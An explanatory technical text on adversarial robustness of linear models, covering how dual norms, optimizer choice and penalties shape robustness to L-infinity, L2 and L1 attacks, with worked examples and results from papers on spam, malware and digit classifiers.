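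### Separable data and the choice of algorithm

When the training data are separable, infinitely many weight vectors classify every example correctly. For any of them, the training examples stay correctly classified under every attack with a radius below

minᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ) / ‖w‖∗.

Let γ be the largest value of this ratio over all w. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses a known result from robust optimization to find the weights that reach γ. These weights have the smallest dual norm among all weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. They are the counterpart of the minimum-norm interpolator in regression.

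In regression, adversarial training with any small enough radius selects the minimum-norm interpolator. In classification, a radius ε below γ does not select the most robust weights. Some w then keeps every margin positive after the attack, and doubling w doubles these margins, so the logistic or exponential loss falls toward zero as w is scaled up. Li and colleagues prove for the exponential loss that no finite weights minimize the objective. The loss falls toward zero in every direction that withstands an attack slightly larger than ε, so the training algorithm determines which direction we get.

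Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest per unit of L2 length. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins account for almost all of the remaining loss and determine the steps. On separable data without an attack, the weights converge in direction to the classifier with the largest L2 margin, which is the SVM solution.

With an attack of radius ε, Li and colleagues show that gradient descent converges in direction to the solution of

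minimize ‖w‖₂ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) - ε‖w‖∗ ≥ 1 for every i.

The attack adds the dual norm to the constraint, but gradient descent still favours a small L2 norm. An equivalent problem minimizes ‖w‖₂ + η‖w‖∗ over weights that give every example a margin of at least 1, where η depends on ε. As ε approaches γ, the solution approaches the most robust classifier.

If the training set has two examples, (2, 1) with label +1 and (-2, -1) with label -1, both have margin 2w₁ + w₂. Under L-infinity attacks, γ is 2, and gradient descent converges to the direction (2 - ε, 1 - ε) for ε below 1. For ε from 1 up to 2, it converges to the direction (1, 0), because the adversary can cancel the second feature.

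Other algorithms favour other norms. Faghri and colleagues show that coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, reaches the greatest possible robustness to L-infinity attacks even though training uses no attacks. Sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, does so for L1 attacks. The table gives the radius up to which both examples stay correctly classified.

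| Training method | Direction of w | L-infinity attack | L2 attack | L1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 1.67 | 2.24 | 2.5 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 2.12 | 3 |
| Gradient descent with L-infinity attacks, ε = 0.5 | (3, 1) | 1.75 | 2.21 | 2.33 |

An explicit penalty on the dual norm also leads to the most robust classifier as λ approaches zero. This avoids searching for the right radius, whereas adversarial training with gradient descent may need an ε close to the unknown γ. These guarantees cover only attacks on the training examples, so a classifier that reaches γ can still do poorly on new data.

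### How quickly gradient descent reaches its limit

Under L2 attacks, gradient descent converges to the same direction as without an attack, but it can do so much faster. Li and colleagues prove that the error in direction after T steps is of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, if ε is set suitably close to γ for that T, compared with 1/log T without an attack. The component of the weights in the wrong direction stays bounded, while their total length grows roughly like log T/(γ - ε), so the wrong component becomes negligible sooner when ε is closer to γ.

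For L-infinity attacks, the proof by Li and colleagues requires very small steps in high dimensions. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* proves convergence to the same direction for any constant step size, with an error of order log log t/log t after t steps. The paper includes a dataset on which the error shrinks no faster than this. Since log log t/log t is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion, practical training may stop well before the weights get close to the limiting direction.

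The loss can also stay high for a long time. The slope of the L1 norm does not shrink as a weight approaches zero, so weights that should go to zero keep jumping across it. With many such weights, the jumps can add up to a large L1 norm. For any number of steps T, the paper constructs a dataset on which the loss after T steps is above a fixed positive constant, whatever the step size. If training continues on that dataset, the loss rises again infinitely often.

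### When a dual-norm penalty helps on new data

The most robust classifier on the training data need not be the most robust on new data. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, compare bounds on the test error under L-infinity attacks for classifiers with a small L1 norm and classifiers with a small L2 norm. They assume that some true weights w* classify every example correctly even under attack. Apart from a shared factor and a shared extra term, the bounds are

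- ‖w*‖₁(maxᵢ ‖xᵢ‖∞ √(2 log 2d) + ε) for a small L1 norm, and
- ‖w*‖₂(maxᵢ ‖xᵢ‖₂ + ε√d) for a small L2 norm.

Suppose there are 10,000 features and every entry of w* and of the inputs is 0, 1 or -1. In the table, a sparse vector has 100 nonzero entries and a dense vector has no zeros.

| True weights | Inputs | Bound for a small L1 norm | Bound for a small L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Sparse | 445 + 100ε | 100 + 1,000ε |
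| Sparse | Dense | 445 + 100ε | 1,000 + 1,000ε |
| Dense | Sparse | 44,500 + 10,000ε | 1,000 + 10,000ε |
| Dense | Dense | 44,500 + 10,000ε | 10,000 + 10,000ε |

If the true weights are sparse, the attack adds ten times as much to the L2 bound as to the L1 bound. If they are dense, it adds the same amount to both, and the L2 bound is smaller at every radius. The dual norm of the attack is therefore not always the best norm to keep small, although upper bounds alone do not determine which classifier has the lower error.

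Tsilivis and colleagues also ran simulations with Gaussian data. Without an attack, gradient descent and coordinate descent had similar gaps between training and test accuracy, but under L-infinity attacks, the gap was larger for gradient descent.

Gradient descent did better when each weight was written as a difference of two squares, wⱼ = uⱼ² - vⱼ², and u and v were trained instead. The model can still represent the same classifiers, but the gradient for uⱼ is proportional to uⱼ, so large weights grow faster than small ones, which favours sparse solutions.

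Adding an explicit penalty to adversarial training can also counter the L2 bias of gradient descent. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2026) studies the penalty λ Σⱼ|wⱼ|^r for different exponents r. The features are independent and Gaussian, and the labels come from a linear rule that may include noise. Other researchers have instead compared penalties on spam, malware and digit data.

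Exact error formulas are available for the limit in which the number of samples n and the number of features d grow at the same rate. In these formulas, an L-infinity radius of ε allows each feature to change by up to ε/√d. Without this scaling, the attack would overwhelm any classifier with dense weights as d grows.

Errors under attack are either examples that the model misclassifies anyway or boundary errors, which occur only because of the attack. With ε = 0.2 and the best λ for each exponent, the L1 penalty (r = 1) gave a lower error than r = 2 or r = 3 when the number of examples per feature, n/d, was small. The advantage came from the boundary errors. As n/d approached zero, they also approached zero for r = 1, but not for r = 2 or r = 3.

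Sparsity helps explain this result. As with the lasso, some optimal solution has at most n nonzero weights, so its L1 norm is at most √n times its L2 norm. The attack can then shift the output by at most ε√(n/d)‖w‖₂. The typical size of the output is ‖w‖₂, so the attack has little effect when n is much smaller than d.

The L1 penalty outperformed the L2 penalty when ε was large and n/d was small. With as many examples as features (n/d = 1), the best penalty exponent decreased smoothly from 2 to 1 as ε increased.

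Vilucchio and colleagues found a similar benefit for attacks that can change the input more in some directions than in others. They measured the size of a perturbation δ as √(δ·Σδ), where Σ is a positive definite matrix, so the dual norm is √(w·Σ⁻¹w). Penalizing the square of this dual norm gave a lower error under attack than an L2 penalty, and the difference grew with ε. Simulations with 1,000 features agreed with the formulas.

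## Spam, malware and digit classifiers under sparse and dense attacks

A linear classifier withstands an attack as long as its margin exceeds the radius times the dual norm of the weights, so the same weights can resist one kind of attack well and another badly. L-infinity attacks change every feature a little, while spammers and malware writers often change only a few features, but completely. Computer security researchers call an attack with an L1 budget sparse and an attack with an L2 budget dense.

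### How far apart the norms can be

The L1 norm is the largest of the three norms and the L-infinity norm the smallest, but with d features the gaps between them are limited:

- ‖w‖₁ ≤ √d‖w‖₂
- ‖w‖₂ ≤ √d‖w‖∞
- ‖w‖₁ ≤ d‖w‖∞

The first limit follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, because ‖w‖₁ is the inner product of the absolute weights with a vector of d ones, whose Euclidean length is √d. The second holds because ‖w‖₂² is a sum of d squares, each at most ‖w‖∞². The third follows from the other two. The three norms are equal when only one weight is nonzero, and they are furthest apart when all the weights have the same absolute value. If only s weights are nonzero, s replaces d in all three limits.

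Suppose each of 100 features equals the label, +1 or -1. One classifier puts weight 1 on a single feature and 0 on the rest, while another puts weight 1/100 on every feature. Both have a margin of 1 on every example. Dividing the margin by the dual norm of the weights gives the radius at which an attack brings the margin to zero.

| Attack | Dual norm, one feature | Dual norm, even weights | Tolerance, one feature | Tolerance, even weights |
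|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| L1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

If every feature must stay at +1 or -1, the attacker causes the first classifier to make an error by flipping one feature, but needs 50 flips to bring the second classifier's margin to zero. Sparse weights can therefore reduce robustness to sparse attacks.

Spreading the weights evenly does not lower the L-infinity tolerance here because the features are equally informative. All nonnegative weights that sum to 1 have the same margins and the same L1 norm, so they give the same L-infinity training objective. Adding a small L2 penalty would select the even weights. When some features are less informative, spreading the weights can lower the L-infinity tolerance, and some tradeoffs between norms become unavoidable.

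### Matching the penalty to the attack

Demontis (2018), in *Securing Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, applies the dual-norm argument to malware and spam detectors. The detector gives malicious inputs a positive score, which the attacker tries to lower. Demontis recommends regularizing with the dual of the norm that measures the expected attack, which is the L-infinity norm for sparse attacks and the L2 norm for dense ones, in line with the support vector machine (SVM) theorem.

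An L-infinity penalty depends only on the largest absolute weight. Every other weight can grow to the same size without increasing the penalty, so the fitted weights tend to be similar in magnitude. Changing any single feature then gives the attacker little more influence over the classifier's score than changing any other.

In a spam filter with one feature per word, equal to 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, changing k words is an attack of L1 size k. It lowers the score by at most the sum of the k largest absolute weights. Each changed word adds the same small amount to this sum when the weights are equal in size, but the first few words account for most of it when a few weights are much larger than the rest.

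Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2016), in *On security and sparsity of linear classifiers for adversarial settings*, compared SVMs with five penalties on spam, malicious PDF files and handwritten digits. The penalties were the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, the elastic net, and a new combination of the L1 and L-infinity norms. The L-infinity SVM was the most robust to sparse attacks as the attacker changed more features. Where dense attacks are more likely, Demontis and colleagues consider the standard L2 SVM a good compromise. The elastic net can give sparser weights than the L2 SVM but is somewhat less secure.

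*Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning* (2018) concludes the opposite, that L1 penalties are the best defence against sparse attacks. It treats spam filtering as a game in which the spammer also needs the altered message to stay effective, so its attacker differs from one with a fixed budget. Against a fixed L1 budget, a small L1 norm guarantees little. The two classifiers in the 100-feature example have the same L1 norm, but one withstands sparse attacks a hundred times as large as the other does.

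### What the octagonal penalty trades away

The L-infinity penalty sets few weights to zero, so the detector has to extract and process almost every feature of every input. This can be a problem on devices with little memory or computing power. Demontis and colleagues proposed the octagonal penalty as a compromise:

(1 - ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞, with ρ between 0 and 1.

With two weights, the points where this penalty equals 1 form an octagon. Four of its corners lie on the axes, where one weight is zero, and the other four lie on the diagonals, where both weights have the same absolute value. The solution often falls on a corner, as it does with the lasso's square. With more weights, the corners are vectors in which some weights are zero and the rest are equal in absolute value.

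The octagonal penalty is also a dual norm. It matches an adversary that can change every feature by up to (1 - ρ)ε and then make further changes with a total size of up to ρε. The first part of the attack lowers the score by up to (1 - ρ)ε‖w‖₁, and the second by up to ρε‖w‖∞.

A variation on the 100-feature example shows the compromise. Ten features equal the label, and the other 90 equal 0.2 times the label. For each penalty, the weights are those that minimize it while giving every example a margin of at least 1. The last column of the table is the number of features the attacker must change to bring the margin to zero or below, if every feature must stay between -1 and 1.

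| Penalty | Nonzero weights | L-infinity tolerance | L2 tolerance | L1 tolerance | Features to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Octagonal, ρ = 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 3.16 | 10 | 5 |
| L2 | 100 | 0.49 | 3.69 | 13.6 | 7 |
| L-infinity | 100 | 0.28 | 2.80 | 28 | 17 |

The L1 penalty has many solutions, since any division of the weight among the ten strong features is equally good, and the table shows the sparsest. The octagonal penalty divides the weight equally among them. The resulting classifier keeps the full L-infinity tolerance and uses a tenth of the features, but its L1 tolerance is 10 instead of 28. The 90 weak features receive no weight until ρ exceeds about 0.976, when they all enter at once.

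In this example, the octagonal penalty loses almost two thirds of the L1 tolerance that the L-infinity penalty achieves. The loss was much smaller on real data, where Demontis found that the octagonal SVM gained sparsity with only a marginal loss of security under sparse attacks. The size of the loss depends on how much useful information the discarded features contain.

### Attackers who can only add content

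The ratio ‖w‖₁/(d‖w‖∞) measures how evenly weight is spread across a classifier's d weights. It equals 1/d when only one weight is nonzero and 1 when all weights have the same absolute value. For a fixed margin and L1 norm, a classifier with a higher ratio tolerates larger sparse attacks, if the attacker can change every feature in either direction.

Malware writers usually don't have that freedom. They can add harmless content to a malicious file, but removing content may stop the malware from working. If the features are counts of certain elements in the file, an attacker who only adds content can only raise them, and raising a feature lowers the score only if its weight is negative. The evenness measure still includes the positive weights, even though they don't affect this attack.

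Evenness measured over all the weights can rank the less robust of two detectors higher. Suppose two detectors with 100 features both give a malicious PDF a score of 5. The first has fifty weights of 1 and fifty of -1, so its evenness is 1. The second has fifty weights of 1 and fifty of -0.1, so its evenness is 0.55. The attacker can bring the first score to zero by adding five elements, but needs to add fifty for the second.

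A defence can account for these restrictions by limiting the weights directly. Demontis describes the Sec-SVM, a standard SVM with lower and upper limits on each weight. If attackers can add a feature but not remove it, a tight lower limit is enough, because a large positive weight on that feature doesn't help them. If they can also remove it, the upper limit matters too.

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) tested the Sec-SVM on Android malware under attacks including some with perfect knowledge of the detector and others with limited knowledge. Malware samples needed about ten times as many changes to evade the Sec-SVM. The paper attributes the gain to more even weights, the largest of which had an average absolute value of 0.5.

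### Pruned digit classifiers

Sparse weights can have the opposite effect under L-infinity attacks. In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained ten linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten ones from sevens, with a test accuracy of about 99.2%. They then pruned each classifier in rounds, each time setting the smallest third of its remaining weights to zero and retraining the others. After 16 rounds, 99.74% of the weights were zero, leaving about two of the 784 pixels in use.

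Under an L-infinity attack with ε = 0.1, the pruned classifiers tended to be more accurate than the originals until pruning began to reduce accuracy on unmodified images. Robustness to L2 attacks stayed about the same or declined slightly. The average L2 perturbation that changed a correct prediction fell from 2.010 to 2.001 in the first round, well before accuracy on unmodified images fell. Classifiers for all ten digits showed the same pattern.

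Small weights contribute much more to the L1 norm than to the L2 norm, which helps explain the difference. Suppose a classifier has ten weights of 1 and ninety of 0.1. Removing the small weights lowers the L1 norm from 19 to 10, but the L2 norm only from 3.30 to 3.16. If the corresponding features add little to the margin, removing them nearly doubles the L-infinity tolerance but barely changes the L2 tolerance.

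Guo and colleagues also derive formulas relating robustness to v, the difference between the two classes' mean inputs, computed over correctly classified examples only. If the classes are equally common and the classifier is equally accurate on both, the average L2 perturbation needed to change a prediction is proportional to w·v/‖w‖₂. For a fixed v, this average is largest when w points in the direction of v, and that direction usually involves many pixels.

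For L-infinity attacks, the accuracy under attack is provably at most a multiple of w·v/(ε‖w‖₁). This expression is largest when all the weight is on the pixel with the greatest difference between the class means. But because it is only an upper bound, a large value doesn't guarantee that such a classifier is robust. A single pixel may vary so much within each class that the classifier makes many mistakes even without an attack.

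The experiments did not include L1 attacks, which should be especially effective against a classifier that uses only two pixels. An attacker who can freely change both pixels controls the classifier's output.

In deep networks, moderate pruning improved robustness to both L-infinity and L2 attacks, so the L2 result for linear classifiers does not carry over to these networks. Extreme pruning could reduce robustness to both, as it did in one convolutional network with 99% of its weights removed.

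### Training in one norm and testing in another

A mismatch between norms can also make a regression model vulnerable. For the minimum L2-norm interpolator w̄, Proposition 7 of Ribeiro and colleagues bounds the extra error under L-infinity attacks at √d times the bound for L2 attacks of the same radius, which is 100 times larger when there are d = 10,000 features.

The factor √d does not by itself mean that adding features makes the model more vulnerable, because ‖w̄‖₂ also depends on d. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, study how the two effects combine. They first show that the expected squared error under attack is always between one and two times

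R + ε²‖w‖∗²,

where R is the expected squared error without an attack. A model that predicts well is therefore vulnerable only if ε‖w‖∗ is large.

For independent features with variance 1 and more features than examples, they use the approximation

‖w̄‖₂² ≈ r²n/d + σ²/(d/n - 1),

where r is the L2 norm of the true weights and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The first term comes from the geometry of the interpolator, which is always a combination of the n training inputs. These inputs span a random n-dimensional subspace, which captures on average a share n/d of the squared length of the true weights. The second term comes from fitting the noise.

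The L2 norm therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d as d grows, while the L1 norm does not, because the weight spreads over more features. In simulations of the part of w̄ that comes from the true weights, Ribeiro and Schön found that the L1 norm was about 0.8√d times the L2 norm when d was much larger than n. They state the underlying result as a conjecture. The factor 0.8 matches the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable, as expected if the weights resemble Gaussian noise.

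Whether the model becomes more vulnerable also depends on the scale of the features. Dividing every feature by √d keeps the typical Euclidean length of an input constant as d grows. This scaling makes the fitted weights √d times as large and leaves the predictions unchanged, but an attack with a fixed radius is larger relative to the features. The table uses the approximations above with n = 100, r = 1 and σ = 1.

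| Features d | L2 norm, original features | L1 norm, original features | L2 norm, features divided by √d | L1 norm, features divided by √d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.22 | 13.8 | 17.3 | 195 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 11.6 | 14.5 | 367 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 11.3 | 14.2 | 1,131 |

Adding more of the original features makes the model much more robust to L2 attacks and slightly more robust to L-infinity attacks. With the rescaled features, the L1 norm of the weights grows without limit as features are added. At d = 10,000, an L-infinity attack with ε = 0.1 can shift the prediction by about 113.

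That attack is no longer small, however, because it can change each rescaled feature by ten times its typical absolute value of about 0.01. Ribeiro and Schön point out that influential examples of adversarial vulnerability, including those of Goodfellow and colleagues, contain this mismatch between attack size and feature size, often implicitly. If we instead rescale the features so that the largest entry of a typical input stays constant, the L1 norm grows only like √log d.

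The same effect appears when extra features improve prediction. In another simulation, Ribeiro and Schön generated features as noisy measurements of 20 hidden variables, which determined the target up to some noise. Once features outnumbered examples, adding more features steadily reduced both the ordinary error and the error under L2 attacks. The error under L-infinity attacks grew roughly in proportion to d when features were divided by √d, but stayed almost constant with the √log d scaling.

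They then tested whether regularization prevents this growth, again with features divided by √d. Under ridge regression, the L1 norm of the weights kept growing with d at every penalty strength they tried. L2 adversarial training behaved similarly at small radii and set all the weights to zero at large ones. The lasso and L-infinity training prevented the error under L-infinity attacks from growing indefinitely.

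Some of this protection came with worse predictions. With enough features, the lasso's weights went to zero, and L-infinity training behaved in much the same way. Dividing the features by √d also lowers the radius at which L-infinity training sets every weight to zero, so a fixed radius eventually exceeds that threshold as d grows. Attacks can't change the resulting model's output because it no longer depends on the input.

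## One strong feature and many weak ones: L-infinity against L1 robustness

When one feature is much more informative than the others, it may be impossible to resist both L-infinity and L1 attacks, even with unlimited data and a nonlinear model. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* for a distribution that Tsipras and colleagues had used to study the conflict between robustness and ordinary accuracy.

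The labels +1 and -1 are equally common. A strong feature x₀ equals the label y with probability p, and -y otherwise. Each of d weak features independently follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. The signal η equals α/√d for a constant α, so it shrinks as d grows.

With d = 10,000 and α = 2, η is 0.02. A single weak feature predicts the label correctly 50.8% of the time, but their sum has mean 200y and standard deviation 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. We set p = 0.977 to make the strong feature equally accurate.

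An L-infinity attack with radius 0.04 can move the sum by 400, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to 2.3%. An L1 attack with radius 2 can move the sum by only 2, which leaves the accuracy at 97.6%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands the L-infinity attack, which cannot change the sign of x₀, but not the L1 attack, which can turn 1 into -1.

The table also includes a classifier that gives the strong feature a weight of 200 and each weak feature a weight of 1. A margin of exactly zero counts as an error.

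| Features used | No attack | L-infinity, 0.04 | L1, 2 | L-infinity, 0.02 | L1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak only | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| Strong only | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0% | 97.7% | 0% |
| Both | 98.9% | 45.7% | 48.9% | 95.3% | 95.6% |

### Why no classifier resists both attacks

Tramèr and Boneh prove in Theorem 1 that, for every classifier, the average of the error rates under L-infinity attacks with radius 2η and L1 attacks with radius 2 is at least 1/2. A classifier that always predicts +1 achieves this bound.

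The proof uses one attack in each norm. The L-infinity attacker subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature, which gives the weak features the distribution of the opposite class and leaves the strong feature unchanged. The L1 attacker reverses the sign of the strong feature, a change of size 2, and leaves the weak features unchanged.

Suppose a classifier receives an input whose strong feature follows the distribution for +1 and whose weak features follow the distribution for -1. The input could be a +1 example after the L-infinity attack or a -1 example after the L1 attack. These two cases have identical input distributions, so the classifier predicts +1 equally often in both, which is correct in the first case and wrong in the second. The same argument applies with the classes exchanged, so the accuracies under the two attacks sum to 1. The worst attacks within the same radii are at least as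 harmful, so the accuracies under them sum to at most 1.

An attacker who can choose the norm separately for each example causes at least as many errors as the average of the two attacks, so the bound of 1/2 holds for that attacker too.

Reversing the strong feature takes a change of size 2 in every Lp norm, but the size of the change needed to reverse all the weak features depends on the norm. With 10,000 weak features, it is 0.04 in the L-infinity norm, 4 in the L2 norm and 400 in the L1 norm. In general it is 2α·d^(1/p - 1/2), which decreases with d if p is above 2 and increases with d if p is below 2. The conflict therefore also arises for other pairs of dual norms, but not for the L2 norm, which is its own dual.

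The result depends on the attack radii. When both are halved, the classifier that uses all the features is correct on about 95% of examples under either attack, because an attack on one kind of feature can no longer outweigh the evidence from the other kind.

### Penalties for an attacker with two budgets

Let ε∞ and ε₁ be the radii of the two attacks. An attacker who may use either norm can shift the output of a linear model by the larger of the two dual-norm terms:

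max(ε∞‖w‖₁, ε₁‖w‖∞).

The same norm gives the larger shift on every example, so the maximum simply replaces ε‖w‖∗ in the earlier formulas for regression and classification.

The L-infinity attack is worse than the L1 attack when ‖w‖₁/‖w‖∞ exceeds ε₁/ε∞, which is 50 for the radii in the theorem. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖∞ is 10,000 for the classifier that uses only weak features, 1 for the one that uses only the strong feature, and 51 for the one that uses both. For this last classifier the two attacks are almost equally bad, with a term of 408 for L-infinity and 400 for L1.

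If the attacker may spend both budgets in full, the terms add up to the octagonal penalty from the previous section, in different notation:

ε∞‖w‖₁ + ε₁‖w‖∞.

With the halved radii of 0.02 and 1, the two terms are 204 and 200 for the classifier that uses all the features. Its margin averages 400 when the strong feature is correct, so it usually withstands either attack alone. When the attacks are combined, the terms sum to 404, which exceeds that average, and the accuracy falls to about 47%. No classifier could do better than 50%, because the attacker can set the strong feature to zero and remove the signal from every weak feature, leaving no information about the label in the input.

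Tramèr and Boneh study a weaker combination, in which the attacker divides one overall budget between the norms. For some β between 0 and 1, the attacker uses a share β of the L-infinity radius and a share 1 - β of the L1 radius. The largest shift is then

βε∞‖w‖₁ + (1 - β)ε₁‖w‖∞.

This is a weighted average of the two terms, so it never exceeds the larger one. Interpolating between the attacks is therefore never more effective against a linear classifier than using the stronger attack alone, whatever the data.

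Against a nonlinear classifier, interpolation can help the attacker. Tramèr and Boneh consider radii that correspond to ε∞ = 0.03 and ε₁ = 3 in the example, and a classifier that predicts the sign of

3·sign(x₀) + 0.02(x₁ + … + x_d).

Taking the sign of x₀ limits the damage from a large change to the strong feature. The classifier is correct on about 67% of examples when the attacker must choose one norm. But an interpolated attack can combine two thirds of the L-infinity budget (0.02) with one third of the L1 budget (1), which is enough to remove all the information from the input, so every classifier is wrong at least half the time. Interpolation gives the attacker no advantage against linear classifiers, so they cannot exceed 50% accuracy even when the attacker must choose one norm.

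Combining L-infinity noise with rotations and small shifts of an image is more harmful, because these changes are not bounded in a norm. Tramèr and Boneh prove that an attacker who interpolates between the noise and these changes can defeat a linear classifier that resists each alone. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, 2022) object that interpolation limits the attacker unreasonably, since an image can be rotated and still receive the full amount of noise. They prove that, for almost the same distribution, no linear classifier exceeds 50% accuracy when the attacker uses both budgets in full.

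In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a network trained against the worse of the two attacks classified 49.9% of images correctly when the attacker had to choose one attack, but only 14.3% when the attacker could use both at full strength. A network trained on a random mixture of separate and combined attacks scored 49.2% and 35.3% on the same two tests.

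A different restriction requires every perturbation to obey both the L-infinity and L1 limits. If k = ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number, the strongest attack changes each of the k features with the largest absolute weights by ε∞. The penalty is then ε∞ times the sum of those k absolute weights. With ε∞ = 0.04 and ε₁ = 2, k is 50, and the largest shift for the classifier that uses all the features is about 10, compared with 400 under the L1 limit alone. Adding the L-infinity limit makes no difference for the classifier that uses only weak features, because its weights are equal, and dividing the same total change among 50 features shifts the output as much as applying it all to one.

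*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested such caps on image classifiers. In 18 combinations of L1 attack, dataset and network without adversarial training, the change to each pixel value was capped at 32/255 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1. The caps preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success, while the median size of the largest change fell by 80%. These networks thus behaved more like a linear classifier with many similar weights than like one with a few dominant weights. The effect of a cap varied more among adversarially trained networks.

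### How accuracy and robustness conflict in regression

In regression, even the true weights can be vulnerable, and then more data does not solve the problem. Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, study Gaussian features and targets equal to w*·x plus Gaussian noise, where w* contains the true weights. If R is the expected squared error of a model without an attack, its expected squared error under attack is

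R + 2√(2/π)·ε‖w‖∗√R + ε²‖w‖∗².

These are the three terms of the adversarial least-squares objective with unlimited data. The factor √(2/π), about 0.80, is the ratio of a Gaussian residual's mean absolute value to its root-mean-square.

The true weights minimize R, and zero weights minimize the dual norm. Dohmatob and Scetbon show that minimizing R + ε²‖w‖∗² gives an error under attack within a constant factor of the lowest possible. For L2 attacks, this is ridge regression with λ = ε².

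The attack radius at which accuracy and robustness begin to conflict depends on the norm of the attack. Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, and s of the true weights are equal while the rest are zero. Up to a certain radius, the true weights are as robust as any others, within a constant factor. At larger radii, the same is true of setting every weight to zero.

| Attack | Radius where the conflict begins | With s = 100 |
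|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 1/√s | 0.1 |
| L2 | 1 | 1 |
| L1 | √s | 10 |

With s = 100, no noise and an L-infinity attack of radius 0.5, zero weights have an error equal to the variance of the targets, with or without the attack. Among models whose error without an attack is at most 1% of that variance, the lowest error under attack is about 21 times the variance. Under an L1 attack of the same radius, the true weights have an error of 0.25% of the variance, so there is no need to give up accuracy.

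Allowing more ordinary error can remove the conflict. For every norm and radius, Dohmatob and Scetbon identify a threshold for the allowed error above which some model is both accurate enough and as robust as possible, again up to a constant factor. For L2 attacks with radius 0.5 on independent features with variance 1, allowing an extra error of 4% of the variance that the true weights explain is enough.

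Dohmatob and Scetbon also give an example in which the true weights are vulnerable to L-infinity attacks with a small radius. The weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, down to 1/d. With 10,000 independent features and no noise, their L1 norm is about 9.8, so an L-infinity attack with radius 0.1 raises the expected squared error from 0 to 0.96. Keeping only the 32 largest weights and reducing each by about 0.03 raises the error without an attack to 0.06 but lowers the error under attack to 0.28. An L2 attack with the same radius would raise the error of the true weights only to 0.016.

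As d grows and the L-infinity radius shrinks in proportion to 1/log d, the error of the true weights under attack stays above a positive constant, but the lowest achievable error goes to zero if the noise goes to zero.

L2 attacks can cause the same problem when the features have very different variances. Dohmatob and Scetbon consider the case where the variance along the kth principal direction of the data falls as a power of k, and the squared true weight along it falls like 1/k^δ. If δ is above 1, the L2 norm of the true weights stays bounded as features are added, and the true weights are robust to small attacks. If δ is 1 or less, the norm grows without limit, and accurate models are vulnerable. In simulations, the ordinary least squares weights approached the true weights as the amount of data grew, and became as vulnerable as the true weights.

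### Networks trained against several norms

Tramèr and Boneh tested whether neural networks face a similar conflict. They trained some networks against a single attack and others against the strongest of several attacks on each image. They also trained networks on all the attacks at once, which minimizes the average loss over the norms instead of the largest.

On MNIST digits, the best networks trained against a single norm were correct on 91.1% of images under L-infinity attacks, 78.5% under L1 attacks and 71.8% under L2 attacks. If the three kinds of robustness did not conflict, one network could in principle have resisted all three attacks on 71.8% of images, but the best network trained against all three did so on only 52.4%.

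Part of this failure came from the training attacks, which follow the gradient of the loss. Networks trained against L-infinity attacks learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, with value zero, so small changes to them had almost no effect and the gradient did not show which ones to change. A network trained only against L-infinity attacks classified 66.9% of images correctly under a gradient-based L1 attack, but 15.0% under one that does not use gradients. The networks trained against all three norms also learned to ignore small pixel values, so their training loss overstated their robustness. A linear model avoids this problem because the dual norm gives the exact worst case.

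The conflict was milder on CIFAR-10. The table compares Tramèr and Boneh's results with those of Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*. The last column gives the share of images that stayed correctly classified under every attack tested. Tramèr and Boneh used an L-infinity radius of 4/255 and an L1 radius of about 7.8, while Yan and colleagues used 8/255 and 12. The networks also differ, so comparing the two sets of results does not measure progress.

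| Source | Trained against | L-infinity | L1 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh | L-infinity | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Tramèr and Boneh | L1 | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Tramèr and Boneh | Both | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |
| Yan and colleagues | L-infinity | 45.8% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Yan and colleagues | L1 | 17.1% | 53.1% | 17.1% |
| Yan and colleagues | Both | 40.8% | 52.2% | 40.4% |

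In both studies, training against L-infinity attacks gave little protection against L1 attacks. Training against both norms lowered L-infinity accuracy by about five percentage points compared with training against L-infinity alone, and lowered L1 accuracy by one to four points compared with training against L1 alone. This tradeoff is far milder than the one in Theorem 1, where good accuracy under one attack rules out good accuracy under the other.

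Tramèr and Boneh's networks trained against both norms reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty was finding features that remain robust on new images. Interpolating between the L-infinity and L1 attacks lowered the accuracy of their best network from 61.1% to 58.0%. This small drop fits the linear result, since a network that is nearly linear around each image should lose little accuracy to interpolated attacks.

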